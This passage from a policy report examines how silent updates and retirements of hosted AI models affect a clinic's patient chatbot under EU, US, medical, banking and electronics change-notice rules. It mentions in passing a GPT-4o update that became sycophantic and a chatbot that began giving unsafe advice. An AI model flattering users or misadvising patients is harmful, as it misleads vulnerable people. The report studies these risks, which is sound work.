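The safety chapter, which covers models with "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones), has stronger rules about changed models. Each provider sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks from its model are acceptable. If further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use materially undermines that explanation, the provider has to reassess the model and update the report. If the change is deliberate, it must finish both before releasing it. The provider also has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

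This is close to what the clinic wants, but the chapter concentrates on different dangers, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A model could get worse at recognising heart attacks without changing any of these risks, and the provider would have no reason to reassess it. The clinic also has no right to see the full report.

### The written agreement

From December 2027, Article 25 of the AI Act will require the builder of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI model for it to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply with the Act. The current text is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* on the European Commission's website.

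The Omnibus strengthened this duty. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and penalise breaches. The final text includes AI models among the supplies that need an agreement, and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Since both sides have to make the agreement, an authority could fine the clinic as well as the provider. A small clinic would face a lower maximum fine, but it would still have to persuade a much larger company to sign something more specific than that company's standard terms.

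Article 25 doesn't mention notice of updates. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that agreements require suppliers to announce changes that could affect risk, because a builder can't ask about an update it doesn't know exists. Schnurr also suggests that agreements cover how performance varies over time and what could make it deteriorate. This information would answer many of the clinic's questions, but these are proposals for discussion, and a provider could sign an agreement that included none of them.

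Schnurr also wants to limit who owes these duties. Under the proposal, only suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system would be covered, and they would collect what they needed from their own suppliers. If the clinic used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, for example, it would ask Amazon, and Amazon would ask Anthropic. This spares the clinic from tracking down every company involved, but Schnurr concedes that Article 25 says little about how the request should travel further up the chain. (CERRE, the think tank that published both of Schnurr's papers, received support or input for the series from companies including Microsoft, which would owe such duties.)

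When a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier has a separate duty to provide technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the supplier has "clearly specified" that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI's disclaimer about medical use might be clear enough.

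The rule on written agreements has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses. Schnurr would add one, but it would not protect a supplier whose conduct showed that it knew about such a use and had accepted it. Under this proposal, OpenAI would have trouble relying on its disclaimer against a hospital to which it had sold ChatGPT for Healthcare.

### When does an update create a new system?

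Before releasing a high-risk system, the builder must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements of the EU AI Act. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

In one of Schnurr's examples, which is close to the clinic's problem, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated, so builders have a reason to define that assessment broadly.

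The clinic could write in its first assessment that it will replace the model whenever the provider retires a version, and that each replacement must first handle 3,000 urgent test conversations without giving unsafe advice. Switching to a version that passed would then probably count as a planned change. This works only if the clinic controls when the model changes, so it could not use aliases or automatic routing.

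The EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites, says that a manufacturer reassessing a modified product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. This saves the clinic little work when the model has new weights.

Some harmful changes may never qualify as substantial. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set its alarms on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a plan covered by the system's assessment, and its accuracy improves. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them. Many small updates to a single system can have a similar effect. Schnurr suggests that authorities consider checking periodically whether such updates together amount to a substantial modification.

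It is also unclear who has modified a system when a provider updates the underlying model. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider. A literal reading could make OpenAI responsible for the clinic's chatbot after an update. The more natural reading is that OpenAI has changed only its own product, so the clinic would have to do the new assessment.

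The rules are somewhat more precise about customers who retrain a model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, discusses a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, above which a modification can create a new model with a new provider. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand conversations will use far less. Abraham and Bucknall describe this as a threshold for substantial modification under Article 25, but it determines who is the provider of a model, not whether a high-risk system needs another assessment.

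### A grace period that a retirement can end

Under the amended Act, systems already in use when the high-risk rules start don't have to comply until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". The Omnibus's preamble says the builder must then comply fully, including with the assessment. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

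If the clinic launched its chatbot in November 2027, the chatbot would be exempt at first. But Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months, and a model with the same lifespan would be retired by January 2029. The clinic would have to replace it, and a regulator could reasonably consider the new model a significant change in design. The grace period best protects products that stay the same, and the clinic can't keep its chatbot the same when its provider decides how long the model lasts.

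### The duty to monitor and suspend

Article 26 gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties from the same dates. They must follow the builder's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and inform the builder and the authorities without undue delay.

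A deployer can suspend a system only after noticing a problem, and Article 26 doesn't require the model's provider to tell the deployer about updates. The Act does require high-risk systems to record events that could help people identify a substantial modification, but Schnurr notes that a builder using a model through an API typically can't see the provider's logs. The clinic's own log would contain the patient's message and the model's reply, but perhaps nothing about the filter or routing rule that had changed.

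### Three updates under the AI Act

The clinic might face any of these changes:

| Change | Rules in force now | Under the high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| The provider adds a hidden instruction | No duty to tell the clinic, unless the documentation becomes wrong | The clinic must judge whether its system still complies; the provider must tell it only if their agreement says so |
| The provider points an alias at a new snapshot | The provider updates the documentation, but owes no advance notice | The clinic may need a new conformity assessment |
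| The provider retires the snapshot | No minimum notice or period of availability | The clinic must assess the replacement; any notice period depends on their agreement |

The AI Act does not require longer notice than Google's 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon. If the clinic's chatbot were not high-risk, the last column wouldn't apply, and the Act would give the clinic little beyond the provider's documentation.

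### Who is liable for an update that injures someone?

Under the Product Liability Directive, injured people can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless, but they have to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The new directive covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

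A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Under the new directive, it loses this defence if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Control covers changes the manufacturer makes itself and changes by others that it authorises or consents to.

The clinic would probably count as the chatbot's manufacturer, because it developed the product and uses it under its own name. Suppose the provider updates the model and the chatbot then tells a patient with a heart attack to wait until morning. If the clinic had consented to the update, it couldn't defend itself by proving that the chatbot had been safe at launch. A clinic that calls an alias has arguably consented to every version the provider puts behind it. The clinic would have a better argument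 if it had pinned a snapshot and the provider had secretly changed it.

The provider could be liable too. The directive counts software as a component, as well as any digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, and a hosted model seems to qualify. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's maker is liable. The patient could claim the full amount from either company, and no contract between the companies could reduce that claim. But the companies can still dispute who ultimately pays, and the clinic's promise to indemnify OpenAI could shift much of the cost back to the clinic.

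A component maker can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. OpenAI could say that the clinic chose to use a general-purpose model with patients who had chest pain, against OpenAI's terms. The clinic would answer that the design had worked until OpenAI changed the model. Courts have not yet decided such a case under the new directive, and the outcome could depend on whether the clinic had kept good evidence from before the update.

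Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. A patient's lawyers might therefore obtain the record of changes that the provider never gave the clinic.

The directive's preamble says that when an update substantially modifies a product, the product counts as reaching the market at that moment, so a chatbot launched in 2025 could fall under the new directive if an update in 2027 substantially modified it. A safer new version doesn't by itself make the old one defective, so pinning an older snapshot is not automatically a fault. A manufacturer that failed to supply an update needed for safety would be in a weaker position.

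If Tessa's users had been in the EU and covered by these rules, Cass could not have relied on the safety of the original scripted program, because Cass made the upgrade itself and the change was within its control. NEDA might also have counted as a manufacturer if it had presented the chatbot as its own.

### Separating security fixes from new features

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. It requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from functionality updates "where technically feasible". A customer can then fix a security hole at once without accepting new features that need testing.

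The clinic would like the same choice. It wants a newly discovered jailbreak fixed immediately, but a new writing style only after ten weeks of tests. A provider could offer this for serving software and some filters, which it can change without retraining the model. Weights are harder to update selectively, as Usama and Qadir found, so a provider could plausibly say that it can't make a model refuse one kind of request without affecting how it handles others.

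The rule will rarely bind a model provider directly. The Act covers products with digital elements and their remote processing, so a service that runs entirely in the cloud is mostly outside its scope. It also exempts medical devices, which have their own rules on changes.

Its definition of substantial modification closely resembles the AI Act's, and Schnurr considers the Commission's draft guidance on it a useful model. The test in the guidance is whether a software update makes new attacks possible or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The clinic could ask its provider similar questions, such as whether an update allows a new kind of bad advice or makes a known kind more common.

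### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which means the risk of incidents on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

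SB 53 doesn't specify how large a modification must be to require a new report. Large developers decide this themselves and explain their method in a published safety framework. They could reasonably conclude that an update that makes a model sycophantic doesn't qualify. Deployers can read the published reports, but developers owe no duty to deployers in particular.

California's AB 2013 has a lower threshold, applying to any update that materially changes a generative AI system's functionality or performance, including by retraining or fine-tuning. That probably covers the updates the clinic fears most, but the law only requires the developer to publish information about its training data.

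New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's SB 53. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, while SB 53 gives them 15 days for most incidents. Neither law requires a developer to warn customers before an ordinary update or to keep an old model available.

Colorado came closest to making deployers reassess changed systems. Its 2024 AI law would have required them to complete a new impact assessment within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect.

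The replacement covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It drops the impact assessments but requires developers of these tools to give deployers documentation and tell them about material updates. These duties may not help the clinic, because the law may not cover a company that sells a general-purpose model rather than a tool for making such decisions.

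## How do medicine, banking and electronics handle a supplier's change?

AI laws leave most decisions about notice of model updates to the contract between provider and deployer. Medical device makers, banks and electronics companies have relied on suppliers for much longer than AI deployers have. Their rules and customs cover who must announce a change, how far ahead and with what evidence, and who decides whether the product stays in use.

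| Field | Who tells whom | How far ahead | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Supplier tells device maker, if their agreement says so | Before the change; no fixed period | Device maker's own tests | Device maker, plus the regulator for significant changes |
| Health software, England | Manufacturer tells health organisation | No fixed period | A safety case from each | Each organisation, advised by a clinician |
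| Banks, US and UK | Vendor has no duty under model risk guidance | None | Bank's own validation and monitoring | Bank |
| Banks, EU (critical or important services) | Supplier tells bank of developments that threaten the agreed service | Period set in the contract | Service targets, reports and audits | Bank |
| Electronic parts | Maker tells customers and distributors | Usually 90 days for a change, 12 months to the last shipment | Maker's test results, and samples | Customer, but silence usually counts as acceptance |

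### Medical devices

ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, requires device makers, where applicable, to have written agreements that suppliers will notify them before making a change that affects whether the product still meets the purchase requirements. A device maker that learns of a change must work out whether it affects the device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the standard part of its own quality rules in February 2026.

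The standard sets no number of days, and it binds the device maker, not the supplier. If the clinic had to comply, it would need its provider's signature, but OpenAI's standard contract promises notice only of updates that materially reduce functionality. The clinic would also need to make its purchase requirements specific. If it had ordered "a hosted model that answers text with text", a version that wrongly reassured patients with chest pain would still meet the order. If the order also required a certain score on an agreed set of urgent conversations, the supplier could check its updates against that requirement.

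A device maker that wants to make a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan lets it get permission in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the process for devices that use AI:

1. The device maker describes each change it plans and the performance the changed device must reach. The FDA recommends only a "limited number" of changes, as FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes.
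2. It writes a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change. The protocol covers data management, re-training, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. Before making a change, the device maker checks that the plan lists it, and that it has followed the plan's methods and met its performance targets. If so, it makes the change and records it. If not, it goes back to the ordinary rules, which may require a new submission.

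The plan is optional, and the guidance covers devices that the manufacturer "intends to modify over time". Suppose the clinic's chatbot had FDA authorisation. The clinic could list the replacement of a retiring snapshot as a planned change, as it could under the AI Act, with its 3,000-conversation test as the target. But it could write little about data management or re-training, because the provider does that work and keeps most of the details private. The FDA might also find the plan too vague if it didn't specify the replacement model.

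The last step assumes that the device maker chooses when to make the change. If Google switches the clinic's requests to another model while the clinic is still testing that model, the chatbot has changed outside the plan. The FDA ties each plan to the version of the device it authorised, so after a significant change outside the plan, the device maker must make a new submission and establish its plan again. Pinning a snapshot that returns errors after retirement would avoid this.

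### When the model inside a device changes

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that addresses this problem. The paper sets no policy, and the FDA asked for comments on it by 19 October. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that the paper recognises that the model's developer may initiate a change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that such models may influence refusals, content policies, output format and version control.

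The FDA asks how a device maker should detect and respond to a model update, for example through contracts or technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes possible rules that range from having the device maker document the change in its own quality system to requiring it to get FDA authorisation before making the change.

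Prior authorisation would be hard to fit into current notice periods. For the most common type of device application, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time an applicant spends answering its questions. If the clinic tested a replacement for ten weeks before applying, it would need at least 160 days. OpenAI promises six months' notice, which would barely be enough, and Anthropic gives only 60 days.

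The discussion paper also raises the possibility of a voluntary "master file". A provider would give the FDA confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the provider's permission. The file could include known failures in health care and "update notification commitments", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A provider might find a commitment filed with a regulator harder to abandon than one on its own website. But the FDA acknowledges that providers have "limited incentive to disclose", and the device maker would still have to prove that the finished device is safe.

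The paper's proposed tests would suit the clinic well. They include checks on how quickly a device recognises an emergency as a conversation develops and whether it resists giving too much reassurance. Sending everyone to the emergency department also counts as a failure. A device maker could repeat these tests after a model update and compare the results with those from before the device went on sale.

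The FDA is also considering whether to accept less certainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly supports this and would profit from the work. In October 2024 it asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test nightly would be enough to detect when a cloud company unexpectedly changes a model. It has also proposed that AI grade the model's replies.

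Nightly tests would catch a large change, but an increase in a rare failure could go unnoticed for a while. Suppose the clinic reran 3,000 conversations every night, and the AI grader caught every unsafe reply but also flagged 1% of the safe ones. If 1 in 1,000 replies were unsafe, the grader would flag about 33 a night. If an update doubled that rate, it would flag about 36, which would look like ordinary variation. The grader's provider could also update the grader.

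Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will readily accept the trade, because the agency has suggested similar trades before and been reluctant to adopt them. Lenz also points out that US quality rules require verification after release when the design changes, while a generative model's performance may drift without any distinct change. A company's usual procedures can also miss a model update. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that an update can alter a regulated product "without any visible code modification", so the product's engineers may see nothing to review.

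Formal rules may take years to write. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and finalised its guidance on change control plans for them in December 2024. But according to Covington, the agency was already approving such plans by 2020, so individual decisions may show what it accepts before its guidance does.

The FDA has cleared at least one device that talks to patients through a language model. UpDoc, a clinical AI company, calls its product the first of its kind, according to McGuireWoods. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. A model update could still make such a device misunderstand a patient, but it couldn't change the protocol.

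### England's paired safety cases

England has two linked standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the health organisation that uses the product. Each must have a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write its own clinical safety case. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI tools that turn recorded consultations into clinical notes calls for compliance with both standards.

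A manufacturer that modifies its software has to apply its risk management process to the change, and the health organisation then has to consider what the change means locally. Both steps make sense because each side knows things the other doesn't. The manufacturer may know that a new version writes shorter notes, for example, without knowing that a hospital's night staff rely on the last paragraph. Under such rules, Cass would have had to revise its safety case before adding generative answers to Tessa, and NEDA would have had to review its own.

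Neither standard sets a notice period or directly requires the company behind a hosted model to warn anyone of a change. If a note-taking tool runs on an OpenAI model, the tool's manufacturer has to manage the risk of an update, but it depends on its contract with OpenAI to hear about one. A clinic that built its own chatbot would be worse off, because it would have to do the manufacturer's work as well as the user's, without a supplier's safety case to start from.

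### Banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses, and they often buy these models from vendors. On 17 April 2026 US regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on managing such models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank should have a vendor's product validated, understand its design, development data and performance, and keep checking that it is accurate and suitable. The same principles apply when the vendor keeps its code, data and methods secret, but the guidance does not require the vendor to announce a change.

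The new guidance excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so for now an American bank that uses a hosted chatbot has to rely on its general risk management to determine the right controls. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. Regulators plan to ask for information about generative AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

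Several of its ideas would still be useful to the clinic:

- The people who review a model should have the expertise to criticise it, independence from those who built it, and enough influence to force a change. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 but couldn't stop the launch. The clinicians who mark the clinic's test should be able to keep the chatbot offline.
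- If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. After a sudden retirement, the clinic could let the replacement answer questions about opening hours while urgent messages go to a nurse.
- Banks should look for weaknesses that several models share. This would help the clinic notice that Google was routing both its chatbot and the model that checks it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

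Banks can learn from results more easily than the clinic can. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, and can compare that with the model's prediction. The clinic may never learn that its chatbot wrongly told a patient to stay at home, because the patient might go to a hospital that never contacts the clinic.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's policy SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they need. These banks have to satisfy themselves that vendors' models meet the same standards as their own, validate how they use those models, and monitor the models' performance against their own outcomes. The policy's definition of a model includes those with qualitative output, so it can cover generative AI. But SS1/23 applies to the bank rather than the vendor, so a bank that wants advance notice of a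 vendor's change has to secure it by contract.

The EU goes further in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which since January 2025 has set terms that banks and other financial companies must include in their contracts with technology suppliers. For a service that supports a critical or important function, the contract must include measurable performance targets, notice periods and rights to inspect the supplier. The supplier must report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere.

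The clinic would benefit from all of this, but the protection depends on what the contract counts as the service. If the targets cover only availability and response time, a model that has started giving dangerous advice still meets them as long as it stays available and answers quickly. Retiring one snapshot may not count as ending the service, so it may not trigger the transition period. A bank would have a better claim if its contract named the snapshot and set a target for the model's behaviour.

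DORA also gives small customers more bargaining power. A bank can tell a provider that it isn't allowed to buy the service for an important function without these terms, and every other EU bank has to ask for them too. A provider can more easily refuse the clinic, which is asking on its own.

### Chips and connectors

Electronics companies have standard procedures for warning customers about changes to parts. JEDEC, an industry association, publishes standards for changed and discontinued parts, and the current one for changes is *Customer Notification Standard for Product/Process Changes by Electronic Product Suppliers* (2025). Chip makers commonly give at least 90 days' notice under it, as Altera's *Quality Policies* state.

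In August 2026, for example, the chip maker Analog Devices announced in *Product/Process Change Notice — 2026-0078* that its factory in Camas, Washington, would make certain chips. The company expected no effect on "fit, form, function or reliability". (Form is a part's shape and size, fit is whether it connects to everything around it, and function is what it does.) The company still notified customers, attached its test results, and told them they could identify the changed parts through its usual tracking of production batches.

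Analog Devices published the notice on 5 August, and customers could receive changed chips from 7 November, 94 days later. They had 30 days to ask for samples. The clinic could complete its ten-week re-assessment before 7 November with more than three weeks to spare, but would finish four days late if it had to repeat its main test.

Texas Instruments' *Product change notification (PCN)* lists what the company includes in its notices: a detailed description of the change, the reason for it, the affected products, the expected effects (good or bad), and the date when samples will be available. The notices also include the test plan and results, or a schedule if the results aren't ready. The clinic would have had far fewer questions after OpenAI's image bug in September 2026 if the announcement had contained this much detail.

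The customer decides whether to accept the change, but usually has to act quickly. Analog Devices treats a customer as having accepted a change if the customer doesn't acknowledge the notice within 30 days, or acknowledges it but makes no further request within 90 days. The notice does not say that an objection would stop the change.

Some customers have more power. In 2026 the connector maker JAE planned to move a mould from a contractor's plant to its own. It sought customers' approval through the Production Part Approval Process, which car makers and their suppliers use to agree on parts and production methods. JAE's *Product/Process Change Notification* scheduled the first shipment for two months after all customers had approved, so one customer that withheld approval could delay the change for everyone.

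The notice also has to reach the customers affected by the change. According to ECIA (2015), an electronics trade association, manufacturers notify their distributors and direct customers, and the distributors pass the notice on. Anthropic, by contrast, tells customers who use Claude through a cloud platform to check the retirement dates themselves.

Chip makers decide which changes are important enough to announce formally. At NXP, a board of senior engineers, managers and quality staff reviews each proposed change, according to the company's *Change Management and Customer Communication*. Customers get 90 days' notice if the change may affect fit, form, function, quality or reliability. If the board wrongly decides that a change won't affect any of these, customers may hear nothing. Altera gives 30 days' notice or less for minor changes such as updates to its list of known faults.

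### Last orders

When a company stops making a part, customers normally get much longer. JEDEC's *Product Discontinuance* (2011) requires at least six months from the notice to place final orders and 12 months for final shipments. JEDEC has since revised the standard, but Altera still uses those periods. Texas Instruments normally allows 12 months for orders and another six for delivery.

To qualify for notice under the 2011 standard, a customer must have bought the part within the past two years and have a contract that requires notice, or have asked for the information and had the supplier agree. Approved distributors count as customers. A hobbyist who buys a few chips from a website probably won't be notified. A qualifying customer can name the person who should receive the notice, which is the sort of arrangement NEDA needed with Cass.

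The supplier must also help customers find another source. If a customer asks, JEDEC requires the supplier to negotiate other feasible options, such as selling the technology and tooling or keeping a bank of unfinished chips for later production. For a hosted model, the equivalent would be to let another company run the old weights. JEDEC doesn't guarantee that the customer will get a deal.

A last order gives a manufacturer time to redesign its product. Suppose a company makes 500 heart monitors a year, each containing one chip, and needs two years to redesign the monitor around a replacement. It can order 1,000 chips and continue production during the redesign. Those chips will work even if the supplier goes bankrupt. The clinic can't do this with a hosted model. If it paid for two years of requests in advance, it would still need the provider to run the model every time a patient sent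 a message. Reserved capacity is closer to a stockpile, but it also ends when the provider switches off the machines.

### What would work for a hosted model?

Samples should be easier for AI companies to supply than for chip makers, because a provider can give every deployer access to a new snapshot at the same time without manufacturing or shipping anything. The clinic can then send the same patient messages to the old and new versions. The sample has to be the exact version that will go into service, though, not a preview.

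Advance notice of changes that the supplier considers harmless would also work. Analog Devices announced a new production site even though it expected its chips to behave as before. A provider could give the same notice when it moves a model to different hardware or changes its numerical precision. The deployer could then run a quick check and do the 150 hours of reading only if the change had affected the replies.

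Treating silence as acceptance would be much riskier for model updates than for chips, because a deployer who misses the notice may get a model that nobody has tested for the deployer's use, while a chip customer still gets a part that the maker has tested against a specification. Requiring every customer's approval would be impractical for a provider with thousands of deployers, since a few unanswered emails could block an update for years.

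The biggest difference is how precisely a supplier can specify its product. A chip's datasheet gives limits for voltage, temperature and timing, and the maker can test a new batch against them for all its customers at once. The datasheet isn't complete, so a factory change can still affect a design that relies on unspecified behavior. But a model's documentation covers mostly form and fit, such as the format and maximum length of inputs. The function the clinic cares about is what the model tells a frightened patient, and no datasheet covers every message a patient might write.

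The clinic and its provider could specify a small part of that function. They might agree on 500 urgent messages and the right category of advice for each, and the provider would test each new version on them before updating. This would catch a version that had stopped recognising heart attacks. The clinic would still need its own test, because even 500 correct results would only support a claim that the model fails on fewer than about 1 in 170 urgent messages. A provider that trained its models on the agreed messages could also pass without making other conversations any safer.

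## Should providers have to support deployers' re-assessment?

A chip maker usually gives customers 90 days' notice and its own test results before it changes a part. AI providers don't always give the notice they promise. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Mistral gave three months' notice before it retired a model in 2026, half of what its policy promised. OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.1. A law could make such promises binding and add other requirements, but there are serious arguments for and against one.

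### The case for a duty

Only the provider knows what it changed in a model update. Chishti and colleagues point out that a deployer who notices different replies can't tell whether the cause is new weights, a revised safety policy, different serving software or chance.

Facchini ran into this problem while testing models for bias. The models had to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. In September 2025 a pinned snapshot of GPT-4.1 offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders. A year later, under the same dated name, the gap was about €13,000. Each test ran only once, so part of the difference may be ordinary variation. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Nothing public shows whether that happened here, but OpenAI could probably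 find out from its own records.

Providers don't always know the effects of their changes, though, so a duty to disclose can't cover all of them. OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update, and Anthropic took weeks to trace its serving faults. But a provider knows when it has deliberately changed something, and disclosing that alone would let a deployer know when to test.

A provider can also run a test once, which saves thousands of deployers from each running it. Suppose 1,000 deployers each spend 150 hours reading conversations after an update, as the clinic does. If the provider spent 1,500 hours on a shared test, and the results let each deployer skip a tenth of its reading, the deployers would save 15,000 hours. Chishti and colleagues doubt that a provider's tests can replace a deployer's, because no provider can anticipate what every application needs. They are probably right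 about most of the work, but in this example replacing a tenth of it saves deployers ten times the hours the provider spends.

Finally, the provider chooses when to retire a model, while its customers deal with the consequences. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for projects that had moved off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of these moves came after the shutdown date. Only about 8% went to a different provider, so a provider that gives short notice loses few customers and has little commercial reason to give more.

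The low switching rate could also be a sign that retirements do little harm. Kim's coders classed 40% of the genuine late moves as repairs to a live product, and another 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakdown. The retirement may have barely affected many of these projects. It would affect the clinic, but a rule covering every customer would include many who don't need it.

### The case against

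A provider that must keep versions fixed may be slower to repair dangerous ones. O'Brien, Ee and Williams warn in *Deployment corrections* (2023) that contracts guaranteeing a minimum level of service could pressure a company to restore a dangerous model, and they recommend exceptions for extraordinary cases. OpenAI's notice policy already includes such an exception.

This is a good argument for an emergency exception, but most updates are not emergencies. In the Future Society's sample, fewer than one in twenty updates focused on safety and security. A provider can also sometimes repair a model's safeguards without changing the model. According to Facchini, Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026 and came back with a new safety filter but the same weights.

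Old models also occupy machines that could run new ones. Anthropic gives this as its reason for retiring them, and the reason is a reasonable one, because customers who want better models need those machines too. But Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again at some point. The obstacle is therefore the cost of running an old model, and deployers who need the model could pay part of it.

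Chishti and colleagues' point about unforeseeable uses is an argument against making providers certify that an update is safe for each customer. It is a much weaker argument against the other duties, because OpenAI can tell the clinic that it has changed a filter, or keep the old version running for ten weeks, without knowing anything about chest pain.

Detailed notices about safeguards could help attackers. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding its limits on Fable 5. O'Brien and colleagues note that in cybersecurity, defenders sometimes prefer not to let attackers know they have been noticed. A provider could reduce the risk by announcing a change without publishing the new rule. For example, it could say that it changed its self-harm filter at noon on Tuesday and expects to block slightly more messages. An attacker would learn something from this, but could learn much the same by sending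 test messages.

The remaining objection is that deployers can protect themselves by bargaining for better terms or running open-weight models. Facchini agrees that an organisation that hosts its own model controls when that model changes. Most clinics, however, cannot host one. Facchini also examined the public terms of five providers and one host and found no clause that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. Large customers may have better private contracts, but even the US government accepted OpenAI's standard clause on updates.

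Deployers could also test several versions of a model in advance and rely only on what they have in common. Facchini found that founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 test runs, across five providers, with an advantage of 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. A deployer could safely predict that the next version would share the bias, and build in a correction. But this approach may not support the clinic's claim, which is about how often a failure happens, because that frequency may change with every version.

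OpenAI and Anthropic both tell customers to test a replacement model before switching to it, and OpenAI describes its notice periods as time for this testing. Both companies therefore accept that deployers need to re-assess. The disagreement is over how much help providers owe deployers, and whether they may withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient.

### Seven possible duties

**Verifiable version identifiers.** Facchini proposes that every reply carry the name the customer requested, the model that answered, and a short code, or fingerprint, that changes when the system does. The provider would pay for the engineering, which should be modest because its software already has to route each request. The provider could evade the duty by leaving filters and routing rules out of the fingerprint, and Anthropic's promise of fixed versions already excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters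 and default settings. To prevent this evasion, an outside auditor would need occasional access to the provider's systems, which would probably cost more than the fingerprints.

Kim's data offer some support for requiring a minimum overlap of old and new versions. Among projects using three Claude models that Anthropic retired with 60 to 76 days' notice, 86% to 97% of the moves away from those models came after the shutdown. For OpenAI's Assistants API, a toolkit that customers had a year to leave, the figure was 14%. Across the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements in the study, doubling the notice was associated with roughly 60% lower odds of moving after the shutdown.

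Notice alone may not explain the difference. Developers had to rewrite software to leave the Assistants API, which encourages planning, whereas 97% of moves away from a GPT-4 preview came after the deadline, despite six months' notice. Some developers learned of a retirement only from an error message. Kim suggests putting warnings in API responses, because an email may go to a contractor who set up the account. OpenAI now publishes shutdown dates in a field that customers' software can check.

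More time also doesn't guarantee more testing. Only 4.5% of the code changes in Kim's sample mentioned a set of tests in their descriptions, and 11% added a line of testing code. If most deployers just replace one model name with another, they won't use a longer overlap for testing. Providers would do better to reserve the longest overlaps for deployers who commit to using them for testing.

The provider would pay for the extra machines and could recover the cost through its prices. It could evade the duty by calling a model a preview for most of the time it is offered, because previews get much shorter notice. It could also evade it by keeping the old version available but making it too slow to use.

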